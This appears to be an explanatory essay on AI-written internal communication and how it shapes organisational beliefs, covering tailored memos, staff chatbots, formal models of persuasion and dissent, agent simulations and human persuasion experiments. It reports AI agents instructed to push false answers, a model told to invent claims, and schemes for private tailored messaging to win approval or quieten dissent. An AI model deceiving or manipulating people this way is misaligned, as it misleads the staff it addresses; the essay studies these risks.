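# AI-written internal communication and its influence on what organisations believe

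## How AI writes, tailors and summarises messages to a workforce

Internal communication consists of the messages an organisation sends to its own members, such as memos, newsletters, briefings and, lately, answers from staff chatbots. For most of its history, a person wrote each message and every recipient read the same words. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, an employer can now draft an announcement, reword it for each reader, answer questions about it and summarise the replies for management. The University of Minnesota's *Spotlighting 2026 Internal Communications trends* (2026) reports that 42% of communicators surveyed by the company Workshop said they use AI daily.

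Unlike most others who try to influence opinion, employers can reach everyone in a group at once, on subjects that affect the readers' pay and prospects, and the readers keep working together afterwards. So a message may change what each person thinks of a plan, what they assume their colleagues think, and whether anyone objects.

Researchers call this technology AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines it as communication between people in which a computational agent works on a communicator's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to reach some goal. One of the paper's main examples is Gmail's "smart reply", a short ready-made answer that a user can pick instead of typing. The term has since expanded to cover language models that write longer messages and adapt them as a conversation goes on, according to *AI-Mediated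 Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025).

Hancock and colleagues were writing about messages between individuals, and they left out software that only ranks or filters, such as a social network's news feed. For a workforce, the definition needs to be slightly wider and cover communication between people in which an AI system writes, changes, selects or summarises the message. When an employee reads a three-line summary of a memo, the software has selected what they read, regardless of who wrote the memo.

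### One announcement, from draft to replies

Imagine a firm called Brackwater that makes laboratory scales and employs 1,000 people. On 1 March it will merge its two service departments. The chief executive has to tell everyone about the merger, which will give 300 people a new manager and cut 40 posts.

The simplest use of AI is to draft one message for everyone. The head of communications types the facts into an assistant and gets a memo back. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* explains that users can choose the draft's tone and length, and Microsoft tells them to review, edit and verify the result. Someone at Brackwater therefore decides the final wording, though on a busy day they may just press "send". All 1,000 readers get the same text, and they cannot tell that AI helped to write it unless the firm says so. Watermarks do little to help them. EU law now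 requires AI providers to make generated text identifiable by machine, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) describes a watermark, with detection open to researchers first. Readers cannot see the mark, and Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, adds that it is harder to detect in text that is short or has been edited. It would therefore be hard to detect in an edited memo of 200 words.

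Brackwater could instead produce a version for each reader. Tailoring means changing a message to fit what the sender knows about its reader; the literature also calls it personalisation or microtargeting. An employer knows each reader's job, site, length of service and first language, and perhaps their answers to last year's staff survey. A field engineer's memo might open with the wider range of instruments that the merged department will repair, while a payroll clerk's might open with the news that payroll stays as it is. The idea is older than language models. Hancock and colleagues mention Crystal, a tool that used a recipient's social media profile to advise the sender on how that person "wants to be spoken to", but left the writing to the sender.

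When software writes every version of a memo, staff control the wording only indirectly. Reading 1,000 memos at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours, so Brackwater's communications staff would more likely approve the instructions, the data and a few samples. Most of the memos would then reach an employee without anyone else at the firm having read them. Each employee sees only one version, and would have to compare screens with a colleague to learn that others exist.

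Employees then ask questions, starting with "Is my post one of the 40?" A staff chatbot searches company documents and composes an answer that nobody approves before the employee reads it. The firm controls the stock of documents and the chatbot's standing instructions. Luke Sinclair and Gemma Saint, two consultants who appear in Comms With AI's *Writing internal comms for AI*, regard out-of-date knowledge delivered with confidence as the biggest AI risk in their trade. They have a commercial interest in such problems because they help firms with them, but the risk is plausible. If a redundancy policy from 2023 is still stored beside the current one, the chatbot may quote either.

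Some firms have built an executive replica, a chatbot or video avatar that answers or speaks to staff in the manner of a named leader. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, then opened it to more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). They can try an idea on the replica before they bring it to him. In April 2026, Meta was at an early stage with an animated Mark Zuckerberg, trained on his mannerisms, his tone and his recent thinking on company strategy, according to The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026). When an avatar delivers a set speech, a person may still control the script. The Straits Times reports that a marketing executive at the storage company Wasabi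 used an avatar to address the sales team in Tokyo in Japanese.

Employees who open a chatbot or a replica usually know that they are dealing with software. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the EU's rules on chatbots have applied since August 2026. But employees cannot tell whether the leader a replica represents would have given the same answer, or even knows that the replica gave it. A replica fits Hancock and colleagues' definition because it stands in for a person. They exclude Siri and Alexa because those assistants represent nobody in particular. A staff chatbot that answers for "the company" falls between the two.

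Employees may see a shortened version of the memo. Microsoft says Outlook shows a summary at the top of an email when the reader asks for one, sometimes with numbered citations that link to messages in the thread. The Gmail app has automatically placed summary cards above longer threads since May 2025, according to Google's *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (2025), though readers can collapse them. The reader knows that AI wrote the summary, but the sender does not know what it contains. Brackwater's chief executive may have spent an hour on the sentence about the 40 posts, but the email software determines whether an employee's summary includes it.

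Finally, AI can summarise employees' replies for management. Viva Glint, Microsoft's staff survey product, includes an assistant that sorts employees' written comments into no more than ten themes, according to Microsoft's guide for managers. It takes in at most 8,000 comments at a time, a limit that Brackwater would reach only if its people wrote eight comments each. The cap on themes would probably matter sooner, since a worry that 15 people share could fall outside the top ten. Managers also write the questions, and "What do people hope for from the merger?" will bring up different comments from "Why do people oppose it?" The assistant is off by default for every role, and each customer decides who may use it. Managers with access can still open the original comments, but the employees who wrote them would see the summary only if management shared it.

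In *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, Sinchaisri and Wang (2026) analyse an assistant that relays workers' reports to one another. They point out that even accurate processing of a message cannot recover information the worker chose to keep private. If a service engineer thinks the merger is a mistake but writes "no comment", even an accurate summary will show only that the engineer had no comment.

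### What it means for an organisation to believe something

An organisation's beliefs are a pattern across its members, and researchers can measure four parts of that pattern. The first two are the average private view and the spread, meaning how far individual answers lie from that average. Anonymous questionnaires measure both. The third is second-order beliefs, which are people's beliefs about what other people believe. Researchers measure these by asking each member to guess what colleagues answered. The fourth is dissent, meaning open disagreement with the organisation's stated view or plan. Researchers measure it by counting the objections that people voice or sign.

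In this example, each member of a ten-person team at Brackwater privately states, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far they agree that the merger is a good idea. Five answer 30 and five answer 70, so the average is 50 and every answer is 20 points from it. All ten correctly guess the average. At the next meeting, three of them object. The table shows four things that might happen afterwards, each of which changes only one part of this situation.

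| What happens | Average private view | Distance from the average | Members' guess at the average | Members who object aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 20 | 50 | 3 |
| Everyone warms to the plan by 10 | 60 | 20 | 50 | 3 |
| The two camps move to 45 and 55 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 3 |
| A newsletter reports wide enthusiasm | 50 | 20 | 70 | 3 |
| Comments move from the meeting to a private form | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0 |

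In real teams, two of the columns may well change together, because people who come to think that their colleagues like a plan may keep quiet about their own doubts. An employer who surveyed only private views would see no change in either of the last two rows, although in one the team members have become wrong about what their colleagues think, and in the other they have stopped voicing their doubts in the meeting but still have them all.

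Researchers report shifts on a 0 to 100 scale, and differences between two percentages, in percentage points (pp). The team that becomes more favourable to the plan moves by 10 pp. If the share of staff who object halves from 30% to 15%, the change is reported as 15 pp.

Common knowledge requires more than an accurate second-order belief. Everyone must know something, know that everyone else knows it, and so on. When a chief executive announces on stage that 40 posts will be cut, everyone in the room hears it and sees the others hear it. If 1,000 tailored memos carry the same figure instead, everyone knows it, but nobody can be sure that their colleagues received it too. That could matter to someone who is wondering whether to object and whether anyone would join in.

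### Informing, persuading, manipulating and propaganda

Managers and their critics often use different words for the same memo, so "inform" and "persuade" need careful definition. Informing people means giving them true and relevant facts and letting them draw their own conclusions. Brackwater informs its staff if it tells them that the departments will merge on 1 March and that 40 posts will go. Persuading people means trying to change what they think or do, by means they can recognise and weigh. Brackwater persuades its staff if it argues that one department will repair scales faster than two, and shows its figures.

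Manipulation bypasses the reader's judgement. Hancock and colleagues, drawing on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, describe manipulative AI-mediated communication as aiming at material deception, perhaps by exploiting cognitive vulnerabilities or inducing false beliefs. Brackwater would be manipulating employees if its software picked out those who had said in a survey that they feared redundancy, and hinted to them, with no basis, that early supporters of the merger would keep their jobs. Many cases are less clear, and Hancock and colleagues say that the line is not firmly fixed and depends on how vulnerable the parties are, what the sender intends and the message's consequences.

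The word "propaganda" describes a campaign more than a single statement. Jowett and O'Donnell, in their textbook *Propaganda and Persuasion*, define it as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour to further the propagandist's own purpose. By that definition, if every newsletter, chatbot answer and manager's script at Brackwater spent three months praising the merger and leaving out the job losses, the firm would be running a propaganda campaign even if each statement were accurate.

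Tailoring makes this harder to judge from any single message. Brackwater might reasonably mention the 40 posts only to the 300 people whose department is merging, because the others do not need to know. The other 700 would then read only cheerful, accurate news, and would probably underestimate how worried their colleagues are. An auditor who checked each memo separately would find no false statements.

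### How researchers test persuasion

Researchers usually measure how persuasive an AI system is with what could be called a one-to-one persuasion test, in which the AI tries to change the views or behaviour of one person who has no contact with other participants. Typically, each participant first rates their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign participants to talk with either an AI that argues for the claim or one that discusses an unrelated topic, and everyone rates the claim again. If agreement rises by an average of 8 points in the first group and 1 point in the second, the researchers estimate the argument's effect at 7 points. They need the second group because people's answers drift a little when they are asked again, whatever happens in between. Keeping participants apart ensures that nobody's rating can depend on what another participant heard.

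If Brackwater sent tailored memos to half of its employees, chosen individually at random, they would discuss them with colleagues in the other half, and the comparison would become less clear. The standard remedy is cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups, rather than individuals, to the conditions of an experiment. Brackwater might have 50 teams of 20 and randomly choose 25 of them to get tailored memos. Teammates could then talk freely, and only conversation between teams would distort the result. However, people in the same team share a manager and hear much of the same gossip, so their answers tend to be similar, and a study of 1,000 employees in 50 teams gives less precise results than a study of 1,000 strangers would.

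## What formal models predict when many people are addressed at once

Experiments on whole teams are expensive, and theorists were studying how groups respond to shared messages long before language models existed. They usually use formal models, which are sets of assumptions about how people form beliefs and act. They work out the consequences by arithmetic or computer simulation. A model can show that an effect is possible and what it depends on, but finding the effect's size at a firm like Brackwater would require measuring the quantities that the theorist assumed. Applying the older models to AI requires a further assumption about which of those quantities the software changes.

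### Learning from the official view

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated a firm whose members learn from its official beliefs, which he called the organisational code, while the code adapts to the members.

Reality in the simulation consists of 30 facts, each either true or false. Each of the 50 members starts with a random belief about each fact, or with none, and the code starts empty. In each round, a member who disagrees with a belief in the code adopts it with probability p₁, the rate of socialisation. The code also moves towards the majority belief among the members whose beliefs are correct on more facts than the code's, at a speed that depends on p₂. Members never observe reality directly and never learn from one another, so all knowledge spreads through the code.

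In March's model, everyone eventually agrees with the organisation's code and learning stops. March ran each setting 80 times and found that firms with slower socialisation knew more when learning stopped. The code can improve only while some people still disagree with it, and fast socialisation brings them into agreement sooner.

Suppose Brackwater's official view, that customers do not mind waiting a week for a repair, is wrong. Ten employees are better informed than the code overall. Seven of them reject the official view and three accept it, so the margin, k, is four. Under March's rule, the chance that the code is corrected in a given round is 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, which is 34% if p₂ is 0.1. If the code is not corrected and p₁ is 0.9, each of the seven keeps their view with probability 0.1. On average, fewer than one of them still disagrees in the next round, and the mistake will probably last.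 If p₁ is 0.1, about six of them still disagree, and the firm has another chance to correct the mistake.

Employees have no personal reason to resist the code, because it is closer to reality than the average member's beliefs, and those who adopt it quickly are better informed for a while. March also tried a mixture of fast learners (p₁ of 0.9) and slow ones (0.1). The mixed firm ended up with more knowledge than a uniform firm with the same average learning rate. The slow learners contributed a disproportionate share of the improvements, and the fast learners gained most from them.

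Some staff turnover helps in a similar way. When socialisation was fast, replacing a modest share of members each round improved the code, even though the recruits knew less on average than the people who left. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later simulation built on March's, also found that a little turnover reduces the harm from fast socialisation. Turnover mattered most when the facts kept changing. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping each round, a firm with fixed membership ended up no more accurate than random guessing, while one that replaced about a tenth of its members each round kept a moderate level of knowledge.

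If tailored memos and a staff chatbot lead employees to adopt the official view sooner, they raise p₁, which in this model leaves the firm with less accurate beliefs in the long run. But AI could also raise p₂ by processing thousands of staff comments that no manager has time to read. March found by far the best results where the code learned quickly from members who were slow to adopt it, so in this model AI that helps management learn from staff looks quite beneficial.

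March's code learns from people whose beliefs are more accurate than its own, but management at a real firm cannot easily tell who those people are. A summary of the most common themes in a staff survey does not identify them. If most employees have already absorbed the official view, the summary will mostly repeat that view back to management. The model also covers only questions that have a right answer, such as how long customers will wait. Deciding whose posts Brackwater should cut involves a conflict of interest, which learning would not settle.

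### A message that everyone knows everyone has heard

Unlike the employees in March's model, most real employees have to care what their colleagues do, since a repair schedule that suits one team is not much use if the others follow a different one. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to get things right and also want to match everyone else. They had central banks and financial markets in mind, but the mathematics applies to any group whose members have both aims.

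Each person in the model receives a public message and a private observation about an unknown quantity. The public message is common knowledge among them. Both contain random error, and the precision of each, α for the public message and β for the private observation, is one divided by the variance of its error. A person who only wanted to be right would give the public message a weight of α/(α+β). If r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching the others, the weight they give it when they act rises to α/(α+β(1−r)). When α and β are both 1 and r is 0.5, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

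Suppose Brackwater announces that the merger will disrupt repairs for 6 months, but a service engineer's own experience suggests 12. If both sources are equally reliable, the engineer's best estimate is 9. Colleagues saw the official figure too, and each has private experience that the engineer cannot observe. The engineer expects that experience to suggest 9 months on average, and so expects colleagues' estimates to average 7.5, halfway between 9 and the official 6. The engineer also expects colleagues to predict an average of 6.75 for one another's estimates. Each further round of predicting others' predictions gets closer to 6, because the official figure is the only information everyone shares. An engineer who gives equal weight to being right and to matching the others will plan for 8 months.

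The engineer still believes that 9 is the most likely figure, and only the plan has changed, so a survey of private views would not detect the effect.

The extra weight makes official mistakes more harmful. Morris and Shin point out that in a large group, private errors tend to cancel out in the average, while the error in the public message remains, however many people there are. With the numbers above, the variance of the error in the group's average plan rises from 0.25 to 0.44 only because people want to match each other.

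This model seldom implies that employers should announce less. Morris and Shin show that a more precise public message does harm only if r is above 0.5 and β/α is greater than 1/((2r−1)(1−r)), which is at its lowest, 8, when r is 0.75. Employees' own information must therefore be more than eight times as precise as the official message before a slight improvement in that message makes matters worse. If their own information is ten times as precise and r is 0.75, the average squared error of their plans is 0.10 with no official message and 0.13 with one. But the range of conditions is narrow, and Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply to Morris and Shin, concludes that the model in fact favours transparency. Brackwater's engineers may well know eight times as much as head office about how long a repair takes, but they are unlikely to have that advantage on the merger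 plan.

The prediction of greater sensitivity is better supported than the warning about welfare. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, analysed a wider class of situations and again found that people who want to match others respond more strongly to public information, which makes the group's overall behaviour more volatile.

These predictions depend on the message being common knowledge, which a tailored memo is not. Its readers have less reason to expect colleagues to act on the same figure. Tailoring could therefore make a message more convincing to each reader but less useful for getting them to act together. Experiments on groups can test whether people really respond differently when they hear a message together rather than alone.

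### Why a shared slant does not average out

Firms often rely on the average of many judgements, for instance when they ask all staff how well a project is going. The average is more accurate than a typical individual judgement because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Errors offset each other in this way only to the extent that they are independent.

Suppose n employees each estimate what the merger will save. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two employees have correlation ρ. To find the variance of the group's mean error, add up the n individual variances and the n(n−1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by n². The result is

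σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n].

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. Suppose 1,000 employees have individual errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the mean error is about 0.3 points. If ρ is 0.2, it is 4.5 points, about the same as for five employees with independent errors, and asking another 1,000 employees would barely reduce it.

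Tailored memos could produce this kind of correlation without anybody noticing. A thousand memos in different words look like separate accounts, but if the software wrote them all from one optimistic brief, they all share its optimism. An employee who hears ten differently worded reasons from ten colleagues may count them as ten pieces of evidence. Morris and Shin mention this difficulty in passing, noting that real people's private information often has elements in common.

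The formula treats the slant as random, as if head office were too hopeful about some plans and too gloomy about others. A firm that always leans the same way adds a fixed error, which more employees would not remove either. ρ was already above zero before AI, because colleagues have always read the same newsletter and heard the same rumours. We would need measurements to know whether tailored memos make it higher than a single memo did.

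### Different messages to different people

Unlike the models so far, the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion gives the sender a strategy. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each situation, and the receivers, who know the rule, draw the correct conclusions from whatever they hear. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) shows when a sender can gain from this with a single receiver. *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) extends the theory to a sender who can give each of several receivers a separate private message.

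Imagine that Brackwater's chief executive puts plans to three team leaders and needs two of them to endorse each plan. Of every 12 plans, 4 are good and 8 are bad. The chief executive knows which are which but wants all of them to go through. The team leaders don't know, and each endorses a plan only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. If the chief executive says nothing, they endorse none, because each plan has only a one-in-three chance of being good.

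Each team leader endorses a recommended plan only if at least half of all recommended plans are good. With one public message, the rule that gets the most plans through is therefore to recommend all 4 good plans and 4 of the 8 bad ones. All three leaders endorse every recommended plan, so 8 of the 12 plans (2/3) go through. No public rule can do better, because there are only 4 good plans.

The chief executive can get more plans approved by messaging each leader privately. They recommend the 4 good plans to all three leaders and 6 of the bad plans to two leaders each, rotating so that each pair of leaders receives 2 of them. Each leader then sees recommendations for 4 good plans and 4 bad ones, so a recommendation is still right half the time and the leader still endorses. As a result, 10 of the 12 plans get at least two endorsements and pass, a success rate of 5/6. This is the highest rate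 possible, because the chief executive can recommend at most 4 bad plans to each leader before that leader stops believing the recommendations. That allows 12 recommendations of bad plans in total, and each bad plan needs two, so at most 6 can pass.

Private messages help because the sender can win over only as many leaders as each bad plan needs. The public message wins over all three when two would be enough. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016) similarly attributes the advantage of a private channel to the sender's ability to treat receivers differently and control which of them act together. The advantage therefore depends on how many endorsements the sender needs.

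| Endorsements needed, out of three | Plans that pass with one public message | Plans that pass with private messages |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Two | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Three | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

A sender who needs everyone's endorsement gains nothing by sending private messages instead of a public one, but gains a great deal when a bare majority of a large group is enough. For example, a sender who needs 501 endorsements from 1,000 employees with the same starting beliefs would succeed about 99.9% of the time with private messages, compared with 67% with a public message.

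The scheme fails if the leaders talk to each other before they decide. The chief executive recommends a good plan to all three leaders and a bad one to at most two, so if all three compare notes, they can identify every bad plan. Only the 4 good plans then go through, half as many as with the public message. If just two leaders talk, they can identify every bad plan that was recommended to only one of the two, and 6 of the 12 plans go through. A chief executive who expected the leaders to talk would do better with the public message.

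The model also assumes that each leader cares only about whether their own endorsement was correct, as they might if each were signing up their own team. If leaders cared instead about whether the plan went ahead, they would have to consider when their endorsement is decisive. That happens only when exactly one of the other two has also endorsed, which under this rule happens only with bad plans, so a leader who worked this out would refuse. The theory requires employees to know the sender's rule and calculate correctly, but real employees rarely know how their employer decides what to tell whom. This might make them easier to mislead than the model's leaders, or more suspicious of everything they receive.

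The main reason to take the model seriously now is that software could routinely rotate recommendations among 1,000 people, which would be tedious for a human communications team. The sources for these models describe no employer that has tried it. Researchers could test the model's prediction that private messages should gain most where recipients seldom talk to each other, such as among home workers or staff on different sites.

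### Who objects first

The team leaders decide independently of one another. Dissent usually works differently, because many people will object only if they will not be alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) built a simple model of such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. His running example is a riot, but he lists strikes among the other uses, and remarks that teachers without tenure probably have higher strike thresholds than those with it.

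In a hypothetical meeting about a merger, each of 100 service engineers will object once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one engineer at each. The engineer with a threshold of 0 objects first, which brings in the engineer with a threshold of 1, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 have objected. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the engineer whose threshold is 1, the first engineer still objects but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two objections. The number of objectors falls from 100 to 1, while the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

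The two groups would look almost identical in any survey. But an observer at the meetings would describe one as a revolt and the other as one malcontent in a contented workforce, and Granovetter warns against inferring people's views from outcomes in this way. An employer could cause the quieter meeting by accident, for example if a tailored memo settled the one worry that would have made the second engineer speak. It could also do so on purpose, by using survey answers to work out who was likely to speak early and sending those people extra reassurance.

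The example is fragile because it assumes that people know their thresholds exactly and never act early or late. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced that assumption with a probability of acting that rises smoothly as the number of people already acting approaches and passes the threshold. At one of their settings, an engineer who is waiting for two objectors and sees only one has a 45% chance of joining in anyway, so the protest can easily spread despite the missing engineer. This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability Granovetter had found, and its effect grew with the size of the group. An employer would therefore rarely stop a large protest by quietening one person, and would probably have to discourage many of those likely to speak early. Macy and Evtushenko still accept Granovetter's broader point that a group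 can get stuck at a level of protest that does not reflect what its members want.

Thresholds don't specify what people privately think while they keep quiet. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view in public that differs from one's private view. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), people weigh two things before they take a side in public. Supporting a side brings social rewards, which grow with the share of others who support it, but misrepresenting their own view compromises their integrity. So what people say depends partly on how much opposition they expect from others.

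One of Kuran's worked examples starts with no open opposition. If people come to expect that less than 20% of others will oppose the government, fewer speak up than expected, and opposition falls back to zero. If they expect more than 20%, more speak up than expected, expectations rise, and eventually everyone openly opposes it. In a variant, nobody openly opposes the government even though a fifth of the population fully sides with the opposition in private.

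The first example can be applied to Brackwater, where employees think that about 25% of their colleagues would object to the merger, so open opposition is about to spread. Then a newsletter, written by AI from a selection of favourable comments, reports wide enthusiasm, and employees lower their estimate to 15%. Opposition dies away, though no employee has changed their mind about the merger. An experiment that measured only whether the newsletter changed readers' own views of the merger would find no effect.

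Management would also be misled, because it couldn't tell silence from support. Kuran wrote the paper to explain why revolutions surprise even the best-informed people, and he cites a September 1977 study in which the CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure, 16 months before he fell. A firm that relies on AI to keep its messages cheerful may likewise not learn of its employees' doubts until many of them resign.

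Employers differ from the governments Kuran describes. Employees can leave, so speaking up is less risky for those with other offers. A firm can also run an anonymous survey and publish the results. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, so an honest survey would correct the expectation that keeps people quiet. In Kuran's model, whether that starts a wave of dissent depends on what people privately want and what they stand to lose by saying so. In some of his cases, no change in expectations is enough to start one.

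### An assistant that relays messages between colleagues

None of these models includes an AI system. Sinchaisri and Wang's model, discussed earlier, does include an AI assistant, but it covers only two co-workers. In their example, two regional managers must adjust their operating plans. Each knows whether their own region needs more activity or less, and each has a private preference about how strongly to respond. The assistant has a company-wide forecast, which it publishes, exactly or vaguely, before the managers report. It then passes each manager's report to the other unchanged.

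Managers may exaggerate what they want, which is a problem for the firm. When the forecast is high, a manager with moderate wishes gains by claiming strong ones, because the other manager will then adjust towards that claim. A precise forecast helps both managers plan, but it can also give them a reason to misreport their wishes.

The firm's best policy depends on γ, the weight that the managers and the firm give to keeping the two plans consistent. If γ is below √2−1, or about 0.41, the firm benefits when the managers know each other's true preferences. Above that value, the firm is better off if they exchange only facts, because each would otherwise adjust too much to the other's personal preferences. In that case, the firm publishes the exact forecast.

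Sinchaisri and Wang give a numerical case with a low γ of 0.2 and a forecast that can fall anywhere between 1.01 and 1.35. The managers report their preferences honestly only while they expect the forecast to be 1.2 or less. The firm's best policy is to have the assistant send the same vague message for every forecast between about 1.10 and 1.30. Forecasts in that range average exactly 1.2, so the managers stay honest even when the true figure is 1.25. With these numbers, their formulas imply that the firm gains and the managers lose on average, compared with talking directly without a forecast. When the forecast is above 1.30, the assistant reveals it and the managers stop reporting honestly, which hurts them more than the firm because they value that honesty more. If the firm needs the managers' consent to introduce the assistant, it may have to widen the range covered by the vague message.

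In Sinchaisri and Wang's model, a communication assistant can raise a firm's performance and leave its users worse off, even without changing their words. They add that a human go-between with the same information and the same ability to commit to a policy could do exactly the same. The result therefore comes from control over information, and AI matters to the extent that it makes such control easy.

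### Groups made only of AI agents

Some researchers replace the equations with language models that talk to each other. These simulations resemble a real discussion more closely than threshold models do, so readers may mistake the results for findings about people.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten AI agents discuss a factual question in a chatroom for 16 rounds. In some runs they instructed one or three of the agents to keep arguing for a particular false answer. After every round they asked each ordinary agent the question privately. With no agent pushing the false answer, 0.6% of ordinary agents were privately giving it by the end, compared with 44.8% when one agent pushed it and 60.5% when three did.

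Most of this was invisible in the chat. With three agents pushing the false answer, the ordinary agents gave it in private in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it openly in only 19.7%. Huang and colleagues point out that people under pressure from a majority usually do the opposite, agreeing with the group aloud while privately keeping their own view. The agents behaved more like people in a group where a minority keeps pressing its case, which psychologists have found tends to shift private judgement more than public statements.

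Having more peers hardly protected the agents. When Huang and colleagues paired one ordinary agent with one that argued for the false answer, 45.6% of the ordinary agents adopted it. In the group of ten, 39.3% did on the same questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The formula for correlated errors suggests one reason. All ten agents in a run used the same underlying model, so they were not independent judges and probably shared the same weaknesses.

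In a larger set of simulations, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks opinions on 55 policy statements in networks of 18 to 42 agents, over 4,400 runs. When one agent tried to persuade the rest, average opinion generally moved towards its position. When two agents argued for opposite sides, opinion settled near the answer the underlying model gives without any conversation. A lone persuader noticeably moved 22% to 52% of agents in the densest of the five networks, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. That difference could have some other cause than density, because only one of the networks was dense.

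These simulations are weak evidence about employees. A model's tendency to drift back to its default answer reflects its training, and a workforce has no single default to return to. Results also vary widely with the choice of model. Huang and colleagues report that two models knew the same 85% of the facts, but one abandoned 25% of those facts and the other 80%. An agent's "private" answer is more text generated from much the same conversation, whereas an employee who keeps a doubt private may be worried about a promotion or a mortgage. Kuran explains silence by risks of that kind, which the agents do not face. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* does not aim to reproduce human opinion surveys, and it uses policy statements chosen to leave room for opinions to change.

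The simulations apply more directly to firms that let AI agents draft, check and summarise messages for one another, because the group there consists of agents. A communications manager who reviewed only the agents' discussion could easily miss a false claim that most of them had already accepted. In the runs with three agents pushing a false answer, agents openly endorsed that answer in only about a third of the turns in which they privately held it.

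## Experiments in which AI persuades one person at a time

Tens of thousands of real people have now taken part in tests of one-to-one persuasion by AI, which makes these tests better evidence about employees than simulated conversations between AI agents. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), is first author of three of the largest sets of experiments. Those experiments dealt with politics and charity, so their results may not fully apply to a firm like Brackwater.

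### What makes AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue in writing with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average version of the AI shifted agreement by 9.4 percentage points.

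Some participants instead read a single 200-word message, about the length of a short memo, from one of two OpenAI models. GPT-4o's message shifted their views by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models shifted views by 2.9 and 3.6 points more. A single message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, provided that people read it.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with an extra 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages from 24 models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message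 political persuasion* and found that, for single written messages, the gains from size shrink as models grow. An employer would probably gain little by paying for a bigger model to write its memos.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. In the method that worked, a model drafted at least 12 possible replies at each step, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that the open-source models achieved without it, and made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average from the same method. Training models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations made no significant difference.

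Changing the AI's instructions did about as much. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques psychologists recommend, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the AI. However, the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so something else about fact-heavy arguments could be partly responsible.

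More claims also meant more errors. An automated fact-check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 78% of claims as accurate under other instructions but 62% when the model was told to supply facts. The researchers estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift agreement by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

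The errors themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An employer could therefore mislead its staff unintentionally. If Brackwater told its chatbot to make the strongest factual case for the merger, the chatbot might produce a long list of reasons, several of them wrong. Restricting it to company documents would probably help, though these experiments did not test that.

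### AI against skilled human persuaders

Employers already have staff who persuade for a living, so it matters whether AI is more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three of their four experiments, a computer randomly connected participants to an AI or a human persuader, who argued by text for one of ten UK policies. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

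The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned bonuses for performing well.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
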